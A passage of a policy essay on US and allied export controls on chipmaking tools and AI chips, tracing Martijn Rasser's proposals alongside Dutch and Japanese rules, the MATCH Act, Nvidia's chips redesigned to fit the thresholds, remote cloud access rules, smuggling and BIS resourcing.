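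In March, Schreinemacher wrote to parliament announcing "additional national export control measures". CEPA's *Netherlands Joins the US Anti-China Tech Chorus* found that her letter repeated, almost word for word, Jake Sullivan's language on keeping a lead. The resulting Dutch rules require a licence to export tools that use certain technologies or exceed certain performance thresholds, according to the translation in CSIS's *Updated Dutch Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. They took effect on 1 September 2023 and covered some deposition tools and ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines, which print finer lines by putting water between the lens and the wafer. Japan's rules had taken effect on 23 July and covered 23 types of chipmaking equipment, including tools for cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography.

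China therefore had six or seven months' notice, and it kept buying. Its share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third, according to the company's quarterly results. Some of this increase was due to timing, since ASML said it was mostly filling orders from 2022 and earlier. But the Dutch rules also did not cover older immersion machines, and Chinese fabs continued to buy many DUV machines in 2024.

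In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over some of these older models too. In September 2024 the Netherlands took back the licensing by adding them to its own list. The Dutch controls were still aligned with the American ones, but Domino Theory's *Dutch Aim to Create Strategic Autonomy With Chip Gear Export Controls* suggests that the Dutch government wanted to be able to decide individual cases itself. Dutch MPs had complained in 2023 that unilateral American controls infringed on their country's autonomy.

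The deal seems to have prevented the worst kind of backfilling, in which the allies openly take over the American companies' business. It did much less to limit ASML's sales to China. According to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, China accounted for 27 percent of ASML's revenue in 2025, compared with the roughly 15 percent that had worried the company in 2022. The *Volkskrant* commentary was right that ASML could keep selling. These sales gave Chinese fabs more of the machines they depend on, though they weren't backfilling, since no American firm had lost them.

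The deal also left the gap in servicing open. CNAS's *Dutch Export Controls Don't Go Far Enough on China* (2026) cites a December 2025 *Financial Times* report that Chinese chipmakers have been upgrading older ASML machines to produce 7-nanometre chips. When the CNAS article appeared in April 2026, ASML was still selling equipment to Chinese customers and servicing it. Machines that the Netherlands allowed because they were old can therefore be used for production that the controls aimed to prevent.

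### Rasser's plan for a permanent arrangement

By April 2023, the allies had not published the details of the January deal. In his *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2023), Rasser said the main criticism of the October rules was that Washington had acted alone, and cited the *Foreign Affairs* essay "The Illusion of Controls". He thought the administration's approach might well work this time, but said that winning support afterwards was "not a sustainable way of operating".

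Rasser's emphasis had changed since he defended the rules four months earlier, but he had not reversed his position. He could think the gamble was worth taking once and still not want to make policy that way.

He wanted a new export control regime, meaning a standing group of countries that agree on what to restrict. Four already existed:

- the Nuclear Suppliers Group
- the Australia Group, which deals with chemical and biological weapons
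- the Missile Technology Control Regime
- the Wassenaar Arrangement, which deals with conventional arms and dual-use goods

The four multilateral export control regimes exist to keep weapons from spreading. Rasser argued that they were no use in a contest over technological leadership, and that the old category of "dual-use" goods meant little when so much commercial technology had military value. Russia also belonged to three of the regimes, which decide by consensus, so it could block any proposal there that it disliked.

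Rasser's model was the set of controls that the United States and its allies had imposed on Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. That precedent suggests that allies can act quickly, but it is a weaker guide to whether they would act against China. After the invasion, those governments largely agreed about the threat from Russia. They did not agree about China, and Rasser himself called this disagreement the "fundamental hurdle". A new regime would give governments that already agree a better way to act together, but it would not resolve their disagreement about China.

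Rasser hoped that more explanation from American officials would help, and he saw signs of agreement: Schreinemacher had said in March that she wanted as many democracies as possible to take part. Rasser also asked Congress to create a special envoy for export controls, who would work full-time on cooperation with other governments, and a larger corps of diplomats trained in technology. These modest ideas are probably good ones, since controls need constant updating and the allies have to agree to each change.

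The most ambitious proposal was a technology alliance that would coordinate export controls along with research, supply chains, industrial policy and responses to economic coercion. Its steering committee might include Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Rasser thought the G7, NATO and the OECD had the wrong members or the wrong purpose. None of Washington's many smaller groups included every relevant country, and they were hard to manage, especially for governments with fewer staff.

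Rasser criticized the proposed "Chip 4" of Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States for having no European members. But his own list of members, which he offered only as an illustration, omits Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips. There are obvious diplomatic reasons for the omission, but an alliance that coordinates chip policy without Taiwan is also missing an important member. The alliance he listed might also be larger than necessary, since controls on chipmaking tools depend mostly on three countries.

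According to *New Momentum, Old Problems*, Japan and the Netherlands would each need substantial legislative work at home before joining a small regime for DUV lithography. They also have reason to fear retaliation. In September 2025 the United States introduced a rule, since delayed, that extended restrictions on listed companies to firms they owned at least half of. CSIS says American pressure over this rule was part of the reason the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch maker of older chips. China retaliated, and the resulting shortage of parts shut Honda plants in Mexico. This strengthens the case for allies to plan together against economic coercion, as Rasser wants, but it also makes them warier of joining the next American measure.

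### A deadline instead of a deal

Congress is now considering the MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in April 2026 that would give countries such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). The bill would also cover more DUV machines. In effect, it would threaten the exemption from the broadest American tool controls that the Netherlands and Japan have had since December 2024.

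The bill is close to becoming law. In July lawmakers moved to add it and two other export control measures to the annual defence bill, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach them, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Faisal also reports that negotiators softened the servicing provision, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, where earlier versions would have banned servicing outright.

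The Dutch government and parliament have objected to the MATCH Act, a US bill to curb ASML's sales. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma said the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026). Parliament wrote to Congress, warning that the bill could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect, as The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports. Prime minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" and then announced his own appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026).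 That article appeared in People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet, and China gains from any quarrel between Washington and The Hague.

Money is still part of the dispute. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, which would be most of ASML's Chinese business. But ASML can afford the loss better than it could in 2022. It had record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 because of demand for AI chips, and it expects China's share to fall to about 20 percent this year. Dutch ministers now talk mostly about who has the right to decide, whereas their resistance should have weakened if lost revenue had been their main objection.

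This gives some support to Rasser's preference for persuasion, since a government may refuse an order to do something it would have done if asked. But persuasion always involved some pressure. CEPA's 2023 article on the Dutch announcement said that "US pressure is working". And after three years of negotiated controls, Chinese fabs still had a supply of DUV machines and people to service them, which is why the bill has support. Rasser wanted allied controls to match American ones and wanted the allies to agree to them first, but his 2023 testimony doesn't make clear which he would give up if he couldn't have both.

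The MATCH Act would give Japan and the Netherlands five months to adopt stricter rules, and that deadline may be unrealistic. Both countries agreed to act in the January 2023 deal, but Japan then took nearly six months to bring its rules into force and the Netherlands took seven. The Dutch government also opposes the stricter rules.

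## Closing the gaps: redesigned chips, cloud access and enforcement

Controls on chipmaking tools can't stop a Chinese company from buying a chip that Nvidia has redesigned to be legal, renting compute in another country, or smuggling chips in. In December 2022 Rasser and Wolf pointed out that the rules allowed both the redesigned chips and the rented compute. In April 2023 Rasser asked Congress for stronger checks on cloud customers and a stronger BIS. His documented views on the updates end with that testimony. He is not on record about BIS's rewrite of the chip thresholds six months later, or about later decisions to sell Nvidia chips to China.

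### Chips made to fit the rules

Nvidia announced the A800 about a month after the October 2022 rules. It calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. The Chinese firms Alibaba and Biren instead cut the processing speed of chips they were developing. Rasser and Wolf expected close scrutiny of whether chips with slower links could still train cutting-edge models.

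The 2022 rules controlled a chip only if it reached both a performance score of 4,800 and a total link speed of 600 gigabytes per second. The score is the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The A100 does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links run at 600 gigabytes per second. The A800 had the same score, but Nvidia had cut its link speed to 400, so it could sell the chip in China without a licence. The H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, was legal for the same reason, although its score was more than three times the threshold.

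BIS cared about links because developers train a large model by splitting the work among thousands of chips, which have to keep exchanging results. But good engineers can work around slow links, as DeepSeek did when it trained V3, the basis for its R1 model, on 2,048 H800s. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* concludes that BIS underestimated how far developers could get with large numbers of weaker chips. It adds that manufacturers could understate the link speed, or sell chips with "configurable" speeds that buyers could change after purchase.

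According to Access Partnership's *Access Alert*, BIS dropped the link-speed test in October 2023. A score of 4,800 was now enough by itself to require a licence, so both the A800 and the H800 needed one. BIS also added a test of performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip that scores at least 1,600 now needs a licence if its density is 5.92 or more.

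The density test stops companies from selling the same computing power in smaller pieces. Suppose Nvidia cut the A800 in half. Each half would score 2,496, well below the 4,800 threshold, and a customer could buy twice as many. But each half would have half the area, so its density would still be 6.0 and it would still need a licence. A lower tier of the rules covers chips that score at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

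| Chip | Score | Link speed (GB/s) | Density | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Free to sell | Licence needed |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | Free to sell | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Free to sell | Free to sell |

Goujon and Kleinhans (2023), in *All In*, thought BIS wanted to deter the leading chip firms from developing any high-performance chips for China. Nvidia still developed another, the H20, which scored 32 points below the lower tier's 2,400 threshold and had faster links than the A100.

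The H20 was slow at calculation but had a lot of fast memory, which matters more for running a finished model than for training one. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) told the Commerce Department that the chip significantly outperformed anything Chinese chipmakers could produce, and that Tencent had reportedly used H20s to train a large model. It calculated that about 4,550 H20s make a supercomputer under US rules, which already banned supplying chips for Chinese supercomputers. A performance limit on individual chips can't prevent this kind of violation, because it depends on how many chips the customer combines.

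### From the H20 to the H200

The Trump administration restricted sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again by August. In September Beijing barred Chinese firms from buying Nvidia's products, according to ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025). In December the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has the H100's computing performance and more memory. The Council on Foreign Relations, which opposed the sale, called the H200 more than six times as powerful as the best American AI chip then available in China. That is consistent with the chips' scores, which are about 15,800 for the H200 and 2,368 for the H20.

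The Council argued that chips are the one part of AI where the United States is clearly ahead. It noted that DeepSeek's chief executive and China's premier had both named the controls as China's biggest constraint. ITIF objected that chip bans hand customers to Chinese firms, much as Baums had objected to the tool controls. Beijing's own ban weakens that objection, because if China will keep American chips out to protect its own firms, American permission to sell can't do much to keep China dependent.

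In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

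Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in its third quarter. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that on 17 November Nvidia told analysts it was no longer shipping them and that its forecast included no such sales. As of the start of December 2026, the United States is willing to license the H200 for China, but Nvidia isn't selling it there. Congress is also moving to ban sales of Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips.

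By Rasser's 2020 test, the H200 still deserves a control, because China can neither make an equivalent nor buy one from anyone else.

### Renting compute abroad

Rasser and Wolf mentioned cloud computing almost in passing, as another reason not to wait, since Chinese developers could do their computing elsewhere. Neither American nor allied controls stopped anyone from selling them cloud services, unless the seller knew the services were specifically for developing weapons of mass destruction. This gap was at least as much a problem for the October 2022 rules as for the case for waiting, and the article proposed no way to close it.

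The cloud access gap predates the chip export controls. In 2009 BIS advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chip itself does not move. By the time Rasser testified, the *Financial Times* had reported that Chinese organisations were training models on A100s through the cloud. One was the AI company iFlytek, which rented access through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. Rasser asked Congress to work with the White House and industry on stronger "know-your-customer" rules, which would require cloud companies to check who was renting from them.

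In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips over the internet (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*). BIS then used its existing powers to release *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes worldwide attention to the diversion of chips to China as the background to the rule. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive.

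The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) controls the chips inside the data centre rather than treating renting as an export. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that the data centre will provide "significant" compute to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will decide applications case by case. Exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories also have to check who owns and controls their customers, a requirement close to what Rasser had requested three and a half years earlier.

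Compute counts as significant when the chips' combined performance score, calculated as before, is above 12 million. That is about 760 H200s or 2,400 A100s. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would have scored about 32 million, so the rule would cover a training run of that size. Data centres that already provide this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements could be challenged.

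The rule leaves some ways round it:

- It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. The same chips can train a language model, so a data centre would need to know what its customer is really doing.
- It adds up compute across data centres only if they are linked. A Chinese developer could rent a smaller amount from several unconnected ones. Training a model that way is slow and awkward, but BIS made a similar bet on the A800's slower links.
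- It applies to data centres overseas. A Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States appears to fall outside it, because nobody has exported the chips. The bill that the House passed would deal with this, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*.

### Smuggling, and an agency to stop it

Chips are harder to police than chipmaking tools because they are small, thousands of customers buy them legally, and they run without visits from an engineer. CSIS reports that the Chinese AI firm SenseTime faced accusations of using intermediaries to buy banned components.

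In the most damaging known case, Huawei got around US rules that barred TSMC from making advanced chips for it. It obtained them through another Chinese company, Sophgo, rather than by smuggling finished products. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says this workaround made it much harder to estimate how many AI chips China can make. US government sources put Huawei's capacity for 2025 at 200,000 Ascend chips, while others projected 700,000 or more, including the chips from TSMC. These estimates come from different sources, so the difference between them doesn't show how many chips Huawei obtained. But one failure to identify a customer may have given Huawei more AI chips than China makes in a year.

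BIS has responded by requiring more from sellers. In December 2024 it added 140 organisations to its blacklist and published new warning signs for exporters, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. Foreign factories already had to presume that an advanced logic chip was a restricted AI chip unless they could show otherwise, and the November 2026 rule removes some of the ways to show it. The rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt in those countries if the seller reports the transaction.

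All this means more work for BIS, which Rasser thought was under-resourced. In his testimony, he proposed that Congress give the Commerce Department more money and staff, widen BIS's mission from export controls to the security of technology supply chains, and make the department a member of the US intelligence community. His model for BIS was the Treasury's Office of Terrorism and Financial Intelligence, which combines economic and security work.

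Commerce officials could already read classified reports, but the department had no full intelligence analysis office. Rasser wanted to create one under a new assistant secretary, and a main job of the office would be to study the long-term economic effects of export controls. This is probably the best of the three ideas, because his own 2020 evidence on how controls backfire came partly from a trade association and a company survey, and such an office could have produced better figures.

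Congress has adopted only part of this. It kept BIS's budget at about $191 million a year from 2023 to 2025, then raised it to about $235 million for 2026. The Commerce Department is still not one of the 18 members of the intelligence community. BIS also has not become the centre of economic security policy that Rasser wanted it to be. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the remote access rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

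More money would not solve every problem at BIS either. Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). If that is right, BIS had too little independence as well as too few staff, and none of Rasser's proposals would have made it more independent.

### Where Rasser urged caution

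Rasser did not think the approach used for chips would work for every technology. He told the commission that clear points of leverage, like China's reliance on a few foreign toolmakers, are rare. Even within AI, he saw limited scope for controls on anything except specific hardware.

In quantum computing, Rasser worried about acting too early. Researchers were pursuing 12 known ways to make a qubit, the basic unit of information in a quantum computer, and nobody knew which would work best. A control on the wrong one could cut off promising research. For the time being he favoured restricting particular users, as researchers at CNAS and RAND had suggested. But soon afterwards, in September 2024, BIS imposed controls on quantum computers with as few as 34 working qubits, if their error rates were low enough. It exempted exports to countries with matching controls, which fits his preference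 for working with allies.

Biotechnology has no chokepoint of this kind. The equipment is cheap and widely available, and many universities teach the necessary skills. Rasser was more concerned about data, because Chinese firms were collecting genetic information around the world. He wanted Congress to restrict sales of Americans' genetic data. He also proposed export controls on the technologies needed to use biological data, including AI and semiconductors.

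Rasser was also cautious about chips with a built-in "kill-switch", which would make them unusable if someone used them without authorisation. In principle this would help with both smuggling and resale, because the switch would stay in the chip wherever it went. He said the research was preliminary and needed much more work before it would be a viable option. He didn't mention that foreign customers may not want a chip that Washington can turn off, and that a switch would give them another reason to design products without American technology.
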